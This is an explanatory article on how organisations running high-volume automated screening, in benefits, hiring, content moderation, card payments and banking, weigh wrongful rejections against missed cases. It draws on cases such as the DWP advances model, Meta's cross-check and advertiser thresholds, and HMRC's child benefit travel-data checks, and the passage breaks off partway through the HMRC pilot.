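# Operator indifference to individual errors in high-volume automated screening

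## What automated screening is and who pays for its mistakes

Automated screening uses software to sort large numbers of people into those who may have something, such as a job interview, a benefit payment or an account, and those who may not. The operator is the organisation that runs the system and acts on its output. A vendor often supplies the software, but the operator makes the decision to refuse someone. The screened person is the applicant, claimant, user or customer the system assesses.

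Automated screening works in much the same way everywhere. A rule or statistical model takes in records, such as a CV, a claim form, a post or a series of card payments, and turns them into a score. The score may be a simple pass or fail, or an estimated probability of fraud. If it is above a set threshold, the operator refuses, suspends, removes or investigates. Otherwise, the operator lets the person through.

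Some systems only apply rules that people wrote by hand. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter in a textbook on fairness and machine learning (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2023), gives the example of an employer that sets minimum qualifications for a job and uses software to reject every applicant who lacks them. Benefit agencies automate eligibility rules in the same way, and their forms may have no place to record a relevant fact. An Arkansas system for allotting home carers had a field for foot problems, and an assessor recorded that one claimant had none because the claimant was an amputee. Content moderation systems screen posts and user reports, and may remove a user's account. In the chapter's example, the user gets no explanation and no chance to appeal.

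Fraud detection more often relies on a model that has learned from past cases. The British Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, and new claimants can request an advance before their first payment. According to the DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the official public record of the system, the model uses claim data to estimate the probability of fraud when the request is made. High-risk requests go to an employee, who approves or declines them. The DWP also sends the employee a random control group of requests, and the employee sees neither the risk rating nor the origin of the referral.

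### Two errors with confusing names

A wrongful rejection is a decision to refuse, suspend, remove or accuse someone who should have passed. A missed case is a decision to let through someone who should have been stopped. Statisticians call these errors false positives and false negatives, but a wrongful rejection can be either one, because "positive" means whatever the system is looking for. A fraud detector looks for fraud, so its false positive is an honest customer accused of fraud. A hiring tool looks for good candidates, so its false positive is a poor candidate who gets an interview, and its false negative is a good candidate who is rejected.

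The law professors Cofone and Strandburg concede in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) that the terminology is somewhat arbitrary, and they adopt a third convention. In their usage, an outcome is positive if it benefits the person screened, so refusing an honest claimant is a false negative even in fraud work. Anyone comparing error rates across studies has to check which convention each study uses. The terms "wrongful rejection" and "missed case" mean the same thing in every field.

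Raising a given model's threshold reduces wrongful rejections but increases missed cases, and lowering it does the reverse. Only better records or a better model can reduce both errors. An operator that considers only its own losses will set the threshold by comparing how much it loses from each type of error.

### Why most flags can be wrong

The base rate is the share of screened people who really are ineligible, fraudulent, unqualified or in breach of the rules. When it is low, even a highly accurate system can be wrong about most of the people it flags.

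Take an agency that screens 1,000,000 claims, of which 1% are fraudulent. Its system catches 90% of the frauds and flags only 2% of the honest claims. There are 10,000 fraudulent claims, so the system flags 9,000 of them and misses 1,000. There are 990,000 honest claims, and 2% of those is 19,800. The agency now has 28,800 flags, of which 9,000 are correct. The share of decisions against people that are correct is called precision, and here it is 31%. In general:

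precision = (base rate × share of frauds caught) ÷ [(base rate × share of frauds caught) + ((1 − base rate) × share of honest claims flagged)]

If the agency refuses every flagged claim without further checks, it wrongs 19,800 people to stop 9,000 fraudulent claims. A vendor could still truthfully advertise that the system is right on 97.9% of all claims, though flagging nobody would be right on 99%. Precision also depends heavily on the base rate. If 10% of claims were fraudulent, the same system would produce 90,000 correct flags and 18,000 wrongful ones, a precision of 83%.

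Real figures can be close to those in the worked example. *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024), by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, gives DWP data on a system that picks out Housing Benefit claims for review. In the pilot, two of every three high-risk cases involved a wrong payment, but after three years of real use only one in three did. One would expect such a drop if the pilot cases had a higher base rate than the ordinary caseload, though the figures don't establish the cause. These flags led to a review and not directly to a refusal, and "wrong payment" includes honest mistakes as well as fraud. A separate DWP exercise, Targeted Case Review, found a smaller share of incorrect claims. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that 20% of the claims reviewed in 2024–25 were incorrect,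 where the DWP had expected 24%.

The DWP reports that its advances model is around three times more effective at identifying fraud risk than the random control group. That is a real improvement, but the model could still be wrong about most of the people it flags. If 5% of a random sample were fraudulent, a model three times as effective would be correct for 15% of the people it flagged.

A strict-sounding rule can still produce many false alarms. In *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, Pollanen (2025) imagines a system that monitors 1,000 attributes of each person and flags anyone who matches at least 15. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching any one attribute. The chance of matching 15 attributes picked in advance is about one in 30 decillion. But the system counts matches on any of the 1,000 attributes, and an innocent person averages five by chance, so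 the chance of reaching 15 is about 0.0226%. In a city of one million innocent people, that would produce about 226 false alerts. The calculation assumes that a person's matches are independent, and Pollanen argues that dependence would make false alerts more likely.

### Who bears each error

An error's private cost is the part the operator bears, and its external cost is the part anyone else bears. The split differs between the two types of error and from field to field.

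| Field | Usual name for a wrongful rejection | Who bears a wrongful rejection | Who bears a missed case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | False negative | The applicant | The employer; honest applicants who lose the place to someone who lied |
| Benefits | False positive | The claimant and the claimant's household | Taxpayers |
| Online platforms | False positive | The user who loses the account | Other users; honest sellers whom cheats undercut; the platform, if people leave |
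| Banking and insurance | False positive | The customer | The firm; other customers, through higher prices |

Operators have good reason to worry about missed cases. The National Audit Office's *Using data analytics to tackle fraud and error* (2025) estimated that fraud and error cost British taxpayers between £55 billion and £81 billion in 2023–24. Benefit overpayments alone came to £9.5 billion the following year. These sums appear in accounts, and ministers and auditors ask about them.

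Wrongful rejections rarely show up in the same way. Cofone and Strandburg point out that an employer with more competent applicants than places loses almost nothing when a first-stage filter drops some of them, whereas each unsuitable applicant who gets through takes up an interview. Operators do bear some of the burden of mistakes. Big Brother Watch put the cost of the fruitless Housing Benefit checks at about £4.4 million, which is staff time the DWP could have used elsewhere, but that sum leaves out the claimants' time and worry.

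The harm from a wrongful flag depends on what follows it. The DWP reports a median delay of one extra day when the model rates an advance high-risk and an employee then approves it. Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare debt scheme, was at the other extreme, leaving recipients to disprove debts they might never have owed. The law can also change who bears the losses. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2025) argue that liability for inaccurate classification would give vendors, and in some circumstances operators, a reason to invest in better models.

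### How many errors, and on whom they fall

Public argument about these systems has mostly been about unequal treatment. The best-known case is COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether American defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found in 2016 that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk at nearly twice the rate of white ones. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, asks what we would think of COMPAS if that gap had not existed. Even without the gap, jailing people for crimes they have not yet committed would need to be justified.

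His point also applies to hiring. A tool that scored applicants at random would be useless, but it would reject good candidates from every group at the same rate and could pass an audit for bias. Journalists who tested Retorio, a product that assesses candidates on video, got much higher scores for the same recording after digitally adding a bookshelf or a pair of glasses. Narayanan knows of no vendor of such products that has let independent auditors check whether its scores predict job performance, as opposed to whether they differ by group.

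The total number of errors can hide who bears them. Cofone and Strandburg describe a system with a 10% overall error rate that is right about 97% of one group and 65% of another, which is possible if the second group makes up a little over a fifth of the people. Two groups can also have identical error rates while one mostly gets undeserved approvals and the other mostly gets undeserved refusals. The number of wrongful rejections and their distribution should therefore be measured separately, and a remedy for one may not improve the other. The two do interact, however. Cofone and Strandburg expect errors against influential groups to draw complaints and political pressure, and errors against everyone else to last longer.

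### Errors that any system would make

Automated screening should be compared with human decision-makers, who are not very good either. Two people with identical circumstances can get different answers because they met different officials, or the same official on a different day. Narayanan notes that traditional interviews are not very effective at finding good workers. In some settings a model could reduce both kinds of error at once. He cites a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues in which algorithmic predictions cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the number of defendants jailed before trial, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no rise in crime.

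Some errors would remain however much effort went into screening. An impulsive crime, for example, may not be predictable from anything in a file. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan put the typical performance of a deployed risk model at 0.7 to 0.8 on a scale where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Gathering better records takes money and reduces privacy, and an insurer that does so may raise its prices, so the people it screens can pay for accuracy too. Cofone and Strandburg accept that a rough initial screening, or even a lottery, is sometimes the sensible choice.

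Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan dispute that the operator's cost-benefit analysis should decide how much accuracy is enough. An extra check may be worth little to the operator but a great deal to the person it would have saved from a mistake. Often that person would gladly supply the missing fact, with almost no effort, if the system had a place to enter it. Joanna Redden of Cardiff University, in Scientific American's *The Harm That Data Do*, likewise treats the certainty of some error as a reason for more review.

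### Telling indifference from other explanations

Some wrongful rejections are unavoidable, so their existence alone is not evidence of a bad motive. Operator indifference means failing to prevent or correct wrongful rejections because they do the operator little harm, however much they harm others. It is easy to confuse with ignorance of the errors, hostility to a group, or a considered decision to accept some errors.

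An operator may not know that it is rejecting the wrong people, and the natural test of whether it is ignorant or indifferent is what it does when it finds out. Amazon scrapped a CV-screening model it had built after testing showed that the model disadvantaged women. But an operator can also choose not to know. Carefully rechecking a sample of decisions gives an approximate error rate, so an operator that closely tracks its missed cases but has never sampled its rejections has a weak claim to innocent ignorance.

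Sometimes the same facts fit both a design mistake and a deliberate choice. An American healthcare system used a model to pick patients for extra care, and the model underestimated how much Black patients would benefit because it predicted medical costs rather than medical need. The usual account is that the developers picked a poor stand-in for health. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan raise another possibility, that the actual goal was to save money. Internal documents on why the developers chose that target would help decide between the two, as would the healthcare system's willingness to change it once the consequences were known.

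Hostility means that the operator wants a group kept out, or welcomes errors against it. Evidence of hostility might be found in the model's inputs, in instructions to staff, and in practices that the operator keeps up even when they lose it money, which a merely indifferent operator would drop. The IMA (2026), a public body that protects the rights of European citizens in Britain, asked the DWP whether its advances model used nationality as a risk factor. After seeing classified material, it was satisfied that the model did not. That is evidence against hostility, although outsiders cannot check it, and it does not show that the burden is even. The DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), found that the model referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, while employees rejected the referred requests at an equivalent rate for both groups. If those rejections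 were correct, honest foreign claimants were more likely than honest British ones to face a check.

The same assessment is a reasonable example of considered acceptance. The DWP set out the alternatives (do nothing, or demand full evidence from every claimant), weighed the delay to legitimate claimants, and acknowledged that for some age groups the model made more referrals and a smaller share of them were correct. It then decided to keep using the model and to retrain it. An indifferent operator would have had little reason to publish the unfavourable results.

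However, the DWP's assessment misses some mistakes because it counts a referral as correct whenever the employee declines the request. An honest claimant whom the employee wrongly turns down is therefore recorded as a success. The benefit is also smaller than it first appears. The department says the model helped cut advances fraud by more than half, but according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, the department's most senior official told MPs that the model had directly saved less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 rejected requests. The retraining's effect on the gaps between groups will be better evidence of the DWP's attitude than its promise to retrain the model.

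An indifferent operator works hard to reduce the errors that hurt it and neglects the rest. Cofone and Strandburg treat such an imbalance as a reason to demand an explanation, not as proof of indifference, because society may prefer one kind of error to the other. Criminal courts, for example, are supposed to let ten guilty people go rather than punish one innocent person. Wrongly denying food assistance to a family in need almost certainly does more harm than wrongly granting it to a family that doesn't need it, so an agency whose errors were mostly wrongful denials would need to explain why.

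Narayanan, working with Sayash Kapoor, hypothesizes that employers buy hiring tools with no proven validity because they "simply don't care" whether the tools work. On this account, the old interviews were also poor, and automation saves money and offers a legal defence. The lack of independent validity tests fits this explanation, but employers may instead have believed the sales pitch. Purchasing records would help distinguish the two explanations by showing whether employers asked for evidence that a tool picked good workers, and whether they bought it anyway when the vendor had none.

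## How the operator's own costs decide how sure it must be

An operator that considers only its own losses from wrongly refusing or wrongly accepting people can refuse large numbers of honest people without wishing them harm. It loses less on average by refusing someone when the probability that they are dishonest is above a threshold, which can be calculated from those two losses.

### The threshold

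Let p be the probability that a person should be stopped, W the cost of a wrongful rejection and M the cost of a missed case. If the operator acts against the person, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so over many such people it loses an average of (1 − p) × W each. If it lets them through, it is wrong with probability p and loses an average of p × M. Acting is cheaper when

p × M > (1 − p) × W

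Adding p × W to both sides gives p × (W + M) > W, and therefore

p > W ÷ (W + M)

If a missed fraud costs a benefit agency £1,000 and a wrongful refusal costs it £10, mostly in staff time on the phone, the agency saves money by refusing anyone whose chance of being a fraudster is above 10 ÷ 1,010, or about 1%. If the calculation also included £500 of harm to the claimant, such as late rent and expensive borrowing, a wrongful refusal would cost £510 and the threshold would rise to 510 ÷ 1,510, or about 34%.

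When a claimant's chance of being fraudulent is between 1% and 34%, the agency gains from a refusal that does more harm than good. If it refuses 100 claimants who each have a 5% chance of being fraudulent, it stops five frauds, which saves £5,000, and wrongs 95 people. Those 95 mistakes cost the claimants £47,500 but the agency only £950, so the agency comes out £4,050 ahead.

Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so the same thresholds apply to a £10 payment and a £10 million loan:

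| Cost of a wrongful rejection relative to a missed case | Threshold |
|---|---|
| One hundredth | 1% |
| One tenth | 9% |
| Equal | 50% |
| Ten times | 91% |
| Nineteen times | 95% |

The criminal courts' ten-to-one preference corresponds to the 91% in the table. Lawyers have reasoned this way for decades. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2026) cites Justice Harlan's opinion in *In re Winship*, a 1970 US Supreme Court case. Harlan explicitly tied the standard of proof to the relative harm of the two errors.

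A full accounting must also include the external cost of missed cases. If each missed fraud did another £500 of harm to people outside the agency, the threshold in the benefits example would fall from 34% to about 25%, so counting everyone's losses doesn't always favour the person screened. The formula also needs an accurate p. If a model's scores of 95% are right only 70% of the time, an operator that trusts them will act on much weaker evidence than it thinks.

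A low threshold can be sensible. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) considers a telephone company that wants to stop customers from leaving. A retention offer costs $50, and losing a customer who wasn't offered one costs two years of that customer's bills. The cheapest threshold was between 4% and 7%, and it saved about $78,000 per 1,000 customers compared with a threshold chosen to maximise a standard accuracy score. Most customers flagged by mistake get a discount, so the error doesn't harm them.

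*From Prediction to Decision* (2026) tested a method on customer departures and Czech bank loans, and found that the cheapest policy in both cases was to intervene on almost everyone. An operator with such costs could stop scoring people and lose very little. Whether that is a problem depends on how the intervention affects the people who receive it, which the operator's calculation leaves out.

Someone has to choose the value of W, and engineers may do it in passing. In *Watchlist Risk Assessment using Multiparametric Cost and Relative Entropy*, Lai and Yanushkevich (2020) studied facial recognition at automated border gates. They assumed that missing a wanted person costs ten times as much as stopping an innocent traveller, which they call "a convenience problem". That ratio gives a threshold of 9%. They then mistakenly swapped the two costs in one formula, which gave wrongful flags a weight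 of 90 instead of the 0.9 their assumptions imply. The mistake favours travellers, but it could as easily have gone the other way, and a traveller at the gate would have no way of knowing.

### Whether to check a flag

An operator that isn't sure about a flag can pay for a closer look. Let q be the chance that the flag is wrong and C the price of the check. If the check always finds the mistake in time, it is worth making when

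q × W > C

Suppose there is a 60% chance that a flag is wrong, a check costs £5, and a wrongful rejection costs the operator £2. A check saves the operator £1.20 on average, less than it costs, so the operator skips it. If the mistake also costs the person £200, a check saves the two of them £121.20 on average, and would be worth making even if only one flag in 40 were wrong.

The operator in this example would skip the check even if it knew that every flag was wrong, because a wrong flag costs it £2 and a check costs £5. Evidence of a higher error rate can't change an operator's decision when a wrong flag costs it less than a check. This limits what publicity about error rates can achieve, unless the publicity itself costs the operator something.

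Almog and colleagues account for the errors that review misses and the cost of correcting those it finds. In their formula, the saving from each error is the share of errors that review corrects, multiplied by the difference between the loss from leaving the error alone and the cost of correcting it. If reinstating a claimant takes £2 of staff time, an operator that would lose £2 from the mistake gains nothing by finding it. The loss in their formula is the organisation's own, though they note that a social evaluation can include wider harms.

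Checks also let an operator use a low threshold without refusing many honest people. With the DWP's advances model, for example, a high score only sends the case to an employee for review, which protects honest claimants only if the employee actually examines it.

*FraudFox* (2026), which describes a fraud detection system for online orders, includes among these costs the price of an investigation, the loss from a missed fraud and the "friction" of investigating an honest customer. It measures friction as the customer's lost future spending with the firm, or the price of a coupon to compensate them. A day that a customer loses proving who they are therefore counts only to the extent that they later spend less. The firm still has a reason to avoid investigating honest customers, and *FraudFox* rejects the simple rule of multiplying an order's price by its probability of fraud because it would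 send almost every expensive order to an investigator, including those from honest customers.

### What volume adds

Volume makes errors predictable. The agency with 1,000,000 claims can expect about 19,800 wrongful flags. If the errors are independent, the total will rarely differ from that by more than 300, so the agency can budget for them. An agency that handles 50 claims a year might make one such mistake or none, and somebody would have to explain each mistake.

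High volume also leaves little time for each case. Spending five minutes on each of that agency's 28,800 flags would take 2,400 hours. With software, refusing someone takes almost no work, but correcting a refusal still takes a person who can read the file and perhaps make a phone call. An operator with a growing caseload will be tempted to drop the human check, as happened with UK child benefit.

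Volume alone doesn't make an operator indifferent. Checking all 28,800 flags at £5 each costs £144,000. If each wrongful rejection costs the agency £2, the checks save it £39,600, which is less than they cost, so it won't make them. If each costs £202, the checks save about £4 million and are worth making. Ten times as many claims would multiply the total costs and savings by ten and leave the decision unchanged. High volume can even give an operator more reason to reduce errors, because it can spread the fixed cost of a better model over more people. An improvement that costs £1 million and prevents 10,000 wrongful rejections pays for itself if preventing each one is worth more than £100 to the operator.

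Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has treated users differently within one high-volume system. The Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program* reports that Meta was attempting about 100 million enforcement actions on content a day, so even 99% accuracy would have meant a million mistakes daily. Meta set up the Board to review its content decisions, and in this case the Board examined a programme that gave certain users extra protection. When Meta's systems flagged an ordinary user's post, the company usually removed it straight away. Flagged posts by users on the cross-check lists stayed up until further human review, which took more than five days on average.

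Meta's cross-check lists included "business partners", such as celebrities, publishers and probably large companies. Meta told the Oversight Board that it added them partly because mistaken deletions could harm its own finances and reputation. Journalists and civil society groups had a less clear path onto the lists. All users were subject to the same high-volume screening, but Meta added more checks for those whose mistreatment would harm it more. Meta gave the Board no evidence that it tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones.

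Meta later raised the threshold for ordinary users too. In January 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would require much higher confidence before removing posts, and acknowledged that this meant "we're going to catch less bad stuff." Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. By the end of March the company had halved its mistakes in the United States, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that the reduction had reached more than 75%.

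The increase in missed cases was small. Bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% on Facebook, and violent and graphic content from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributed part of the increase to people sharing more of such posts. The company had also switched off some faulty systems and improved others, so the higher threshold was not the only reason mistakes fell. But Meta could have made far fewer mistakes earlier, with only a modest increase in missed cases. It made the change once its leadership decided that wrongful removals mattered more.

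The improvement wasn't steady. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) reported that the number of false positives more than doubled in the last quarter of 2025.

### Meta's 95% threshold for advertisers

Meta applied a different standard to the businesses that paid it. It banned an advertiser only if its automated systems were at least 95% certain that the advertiser was committing fraud, according to internal documents that Jeff Horwitz reported on in November 2025. His report is among the prize-winning work collected on the Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

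Under the threshold formula, a 95% cutoff suits an operator that loses 19 times as much from banning an honest advertiser as from keeping a fraudulent one. The ratio is plausible because a fraudulent advertiser also pays for its ads. Meta earned about $7 billion a year from the most obviously suspicious scam ads, according to a document from late 2024. It expected fines of up to $1 billion, but according to another document, ads with a higher legal risk brought in an estimated $3.5 billion every six months, almost certainly more than the cost of any regulatory settlement. The users who lost their savings bore most of the cost of a missed case.

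A high threshold alone isn't evidence of indifference. A mistaken ban can ruin a small business that finds its customers on Facebook, and an operator that fully counted this harm might also require near certainty. Meta's treatment of repeat offenders is harder to explain this way. It blocked a small advertiser after at least eight flags for promoting financial fraud, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes and stay open. Losing an advertiser with a larger budget costs Meta more, but that advertiser's scams are no less harmful to their victims.

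According to the documents, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers in the first half of 2025 also wasn't allowed to take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue, or about $135 million. This limit covered revenue lost from legitimate ads that the team blocked by mistake as well as from scams, so each wrongful block reduced how much fraud the team could stop.

Meta disputes much of this account. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the documents gave "a selective view", that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million scam ads in 2025. In the replies Reuters quoted, he did not contest the 95% figure. He also defended charging suspects below the threshold more in Meta's ad auctions instead of banning them. He said tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue, and that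 a company that cared only about revenue would have had no reason to accept the drop in revenue.

The amount of money at stake is also disputed. Reuters reported an internal projection that about 10% of Meta's 2024 revenue would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Stone called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive". In The Media Leader's *Meta admits revenue from fraud and scam ads ‘might’ have accounted for* (2026), a Meta security policy manager says real scams might have made up 3–4%. Even the lower estimate would be several billion dollars.

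Legal liability for users' scam losses would raise M and lower the threshold for a ban. Carrier Management (2025) reported an internal analysis which estimated that rules imposing this liability in Europe and Britain could cost Meta as much as $9.3 billion. American courts have not consistently imposed such costs. MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads* (2026) reports that a federal judge threw out a lawsuit over Facebook ads by fraudsters. Damages for wrongful decisions would raise W, and with it the threshold.

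Meta's removals of ordinary posts offer a rough comparison. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put their average precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram in mid-2026. The 95% for advertisers was a minimum, so if the scores were accurate, the average precision of those bans was higher than that. Some gap is reasonable because removing one post is a lighter penalty than banning an advertiser. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) noted that about one in ten removals was a mistake, but that these mistakes made up less than 0.1% of everything users produced.

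### Card payments and bank accounts

A shop that wrongly declines a card loses a sale, so a wrongful rejection costs it much more than it costs a benefits agency. Suppose a shop sells something for £100 that it bought for £80. A wrongful decline loses £20 of profit, and a missed fraud loses £80 of goods, so the shop loses less on average by declining whenever the probability of fraud is above 20%. If the wrongly declined customer never returns and would have brought in another £80 of profit over the years, the cost of a wrongful decline, W, rises to £100 and the threshold rises to 56%.

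The card industry does count wrongful declines. In 2015 the research firm Javelin estimated that they had cost American merchants $118 billion in sales the previous year, against $9 billion of real card fraud, according to the trade magazine Digital Transactions. About 33 million adults, or 15% of cardholders, had at least one payment wrongly declined for suspected fraud. The comparison overstates the difference, because a merchant that loses a $100 sale keeps the goods, and some customers will have paid another way. At a profit margin of 10%, the $118 billion would be about $12 billion in lost profit, still more than the $9 billion of fraud.

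More recent evidence suggests that merchants care about the problem and haven't solved it. Visa, which sells payment services to merchants, says that payment success rate and revenue ranked as the top two of 14 measures in a 2026 survey of online merchants. The survey also found that false positives were still rising, although fraud had fallen for a second year. When mistakes cost an operator a lot, it has a reason to look for them, but it may not find a cheap way to prevent them.

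The bank that issued the card can also decline a payment. If it earns £1 from a £100 purchase and would have to refund the full amount for fraud, its threshold for declining is about a 1% chance of fraud, whereas the merchant would want 20% or more. How fraud losses are divided therefore affects how many honest customers get through. This division can change. The Kansas City Fed (2026) reports that between 2021 and 2023, losses from in-person card fraud on one major type of network fell by 1.0 basis point (a hundredth of a percent) for merchants and 0.2 for issuers, but rose by 0.8 for cardholders. To the extent that cardholders bear the losses, missed fraud also costs people other than the operator.

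Banks deciding whether to close an account face the opposite balance of costs. A small customer brings a bank little profit, while regulators can punish it heavily for letting criminals move money. TD Bank agreed in October 2024 to pay American authorities about $3 billion over failures in its controls against money laundering. Suppose a customer is worth £100 to a bank, and each launderer it misses adds £20,000 to the penalties it can expect. The bank will close any account with more than a 0.5% chance of belonging to a launderer. At that threshold, it closes 199 honest customers' accounts for every launderer's. If the bank also counted £1,000 for the harm to an honest customer who suddenly can't receive wages or pay rent, the threshold would rise to about 5%.

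These sums are only illustrative. Regulators usually fine a bank for weak controls, not for each criminal it fails to catch, so no bank knows its M precisely. Laundering also seriously harms others, and legislators presumably wanted some of the caution that fines produce. The formula does imply that a bank will be slower to close a rich suspect's account than a poor one's, as Meta was with its high-value advertisers. Checking this would require a count of wrongful closures, but a bank has little occasion to find out whether the owner of a closed account was honest.

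### When cameras could overrule tennis umpires

It is usually hard to tell whether a change in costs has changed decisions, because nobody knows which decisions were right. Professional tennis is an exception. In March 2006, tournaments began letting players challenge line calls using Hawk-Eye, a camera system that works out where the ball landed. Hawk-Eye had already recorded matches at some tournaments before then, so Almog and colleagues could judge umpires against the same measurements with and without review. They reconstructed the umpires' initial calls in 698 men's singles matches, 109 without review and 589 with it.

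Hawk-Eye review made wrong "out" calls more awkward than wrong "in" calls. If review reverses a wrong "in" call, the point is normally over. A wrong "out" call has already stopped the rally, so the chair umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may argue about that too. In screening terms, an "out" call is a decision against the player who hit the ball. If W has risen, umpires should want to be surer before calling a ball out.

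The umpires appear to have done this, and the clearest effect of review on their initial calls was to replace some errors with others. Among balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, the share they wrongly called in rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. Among balls up to 20 mm inside it, the share they wrongly called out fell by 4.1 points. Across all calls within 100 mm, the error rate fell by 1.1 points, which was not statistically significant. On the closest serves, where the ball is fastest, the error rate rose by 7.3 points.

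The estimates are imprecise. The fall in wrong "out" calls is not statistically significant by itself. The change just outside the line differs from the average change in the first 40 mm inside it by 14.5 points, which is significant. When Almog and colleagues looked only at tournaments that appeared in both periods, this gap shrank to 10.2 points and was no longer significant. Review was also not assigned to tournaments at random. However, umpires also changed their calls within matches. After Hawk-Eye publicly reversed a call, they shifted their calls away from that type of error, and the shift was larger when the error was a wrong "out".

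A later study of baseball found a similar result. In 2026 the American major leagues began letting players challenge an umpire's call on whether a pitch was in the strike zone. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than four million pitches and 8,447 challenges, of which 54% succeeded. After a reversal, umpires adjusted their calls near the relevant edge of the zone, but the change did not consistently last into the next game. The leagues also redefined the zone that season, which complicates comparisons with earlier years. Players left many wrong calls unchallenged, and umpires got no correction on those.

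These reactions affect the value of a check. Almog and colleagues calculated how much a tournament could justify paying for Hawk-Eye, which cost up to $50,000 per court per week. If wrong "in" and wrong "out" calls are equally bad and corrections are free, accounting for the change in umpires' behaviour makes review worth about 32% more. If a wrong "in" call is more than about four times as bad as a wrong "out" call, accounting for that change makes review worth less. The simple checking formula omits this effect because it treats the number of flags and errors as fixed.

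Hawk-Eye, which is almost always right, can overturn a tennis umpire's call within seconds in front of a crowd. A company that reverses an automated refusal months later, in a private letter, suffers much less. The umpires' response is evidence that decision-makers react to what they suffer for each error, including embarrassment. It gives no reason to expect a response from an operator that loses nothing when a decision is reversed.

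### Where competition and reputation help

Defenders of automated screening can argue that the market supplies the missing part of W. An operator that keeps turning away good customers will lose them to its rivals, so it will become careful without any regulator. The argument works quite well for card payments. Javelin's *False-Positive Card Declines Push Consumers to Abandon Issuers and Merchants* (2015) describes this loss of customers in its title, and the "friction" in *FraudFox* is an attempt to price it. In the shop example, counting the customer's future purchases moved the threshold from 20% to 56%.

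Competition makes an operator count only its own losses when it wrongly turns a customer away. A shopper who can go to the shop next door suffers little, so the first shop's lost profit may be a fair measure of the harm. But a customer who loses a bank account may suffer far more than the bank earned from them, and if rival banks buy the same fraud scores, the next one may refuse them too. Competition can also discourage leniency, since the bank that is slowest to close suspicious accounts will attract more of the people whose accounts other banks have closed.

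The risk of driving people away gives an operator a reason to avoid errors only if those people can leave and their leaving would hurt it. A benefit claimant has no other agency to apply to. A seller whose customers are all on one platform can open an account elsewhere, but the customers may not follow. Job applicants can go to another employer, but an employer with plenty of good applicants loses little when they do.

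Concern for reputation can make some operators reduce errors when competition doesn't. Complaints about censorship preceded Meta's decision to remove fewer posts, and wrongful removals fell afterward. But bad publicity tends to follow errors that many people see or that affect someone famous, and an operator can respond by protecting famous users, as Meta did with cross-check. Bad publicity can also make wrongful decisions more likely. The reports on scam advertising have given Meta a reason to ban advertisers on weaker evidence, and some of the businesses banned as a result will be honest.

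## Dropping a check to handle more cases: UK child benefit, 2024 to 2026

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families, who can't claim it from anyone else. Between August and October 2025, HMRC stopped payments to 23,794 claimants because travel records suggested they had moved abroad. About 14,400 of them were eligible. HMRC had tested this scheme a year earlier with a check that would have spared many of these families, but postponed the check when it expanded the scheme.

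The fullest account is the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). HMRC had a real problem to solve, because parents can claim for a newborn and have no further contact with HMRC until the child turns 16. A family that moves abroad without reporting it may therefore be overpaid for years. HMRC put child benefit overpayments from all causes at £270 million in 2024–25, or 2% of spending.

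The National Audit Office, which audits government accounts, qualified its opinion on HMRC's accounts because of these losses. HMRC's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2026) with the Home Office, the ministry that holds the travel records, lists removing that qualification among the scheme's aims. HMRC therefore had an annual estimate of the cases it missed and an auditor that objected to them, but nothing similar for wrongful suspensions.

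### Matching travel records to claims

HMRC sends the Home Office claimants' names, addresses, dates of birth and National Insurance numbers. The Home Office compares them with the passenger details that airlines supply before departure, and returns a list of people who seem to have been out of the country for at least 12 weeks. HMRC then opens enquiries by writing to the people on the list and asking them to prove that they live in Britain.

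The travel records have several known gaps. They show who intended to travel, so someone who misses a flight can appear to have left the country. The pilot and the first rollout used only flight data, so a family that flew out and came home by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel seemed never to have returned. The same happened to families from Northern Ireland who flew out of Belfast, flew back to Dublin and drove home across the border.

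Some records also belonged to the wrong person. The Detail, the news site that first exposed the problem, reported in *'Deeply troubling'* that HMRC stopped payments to Tina Pearson, a single parent in east Yorkshire, because she had supposedly moved to Spain. She had never been there and had no passport.

The Home Office had warned HMRC that the records could not prove where someone lived and were only a starting point for enquiries, and HMRC designed its pilot accordingly.

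### The pilot and its payroll check

The pilot ran from March to December 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office returned 4,262 matches. HMRC dropped 79 after basic checks, for example because the claimant had died or was working abroad for the government. Experienced staff then looked up the other 4,183 in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers deduct income tax, and removed 527 who appeared to still be working in Britain.

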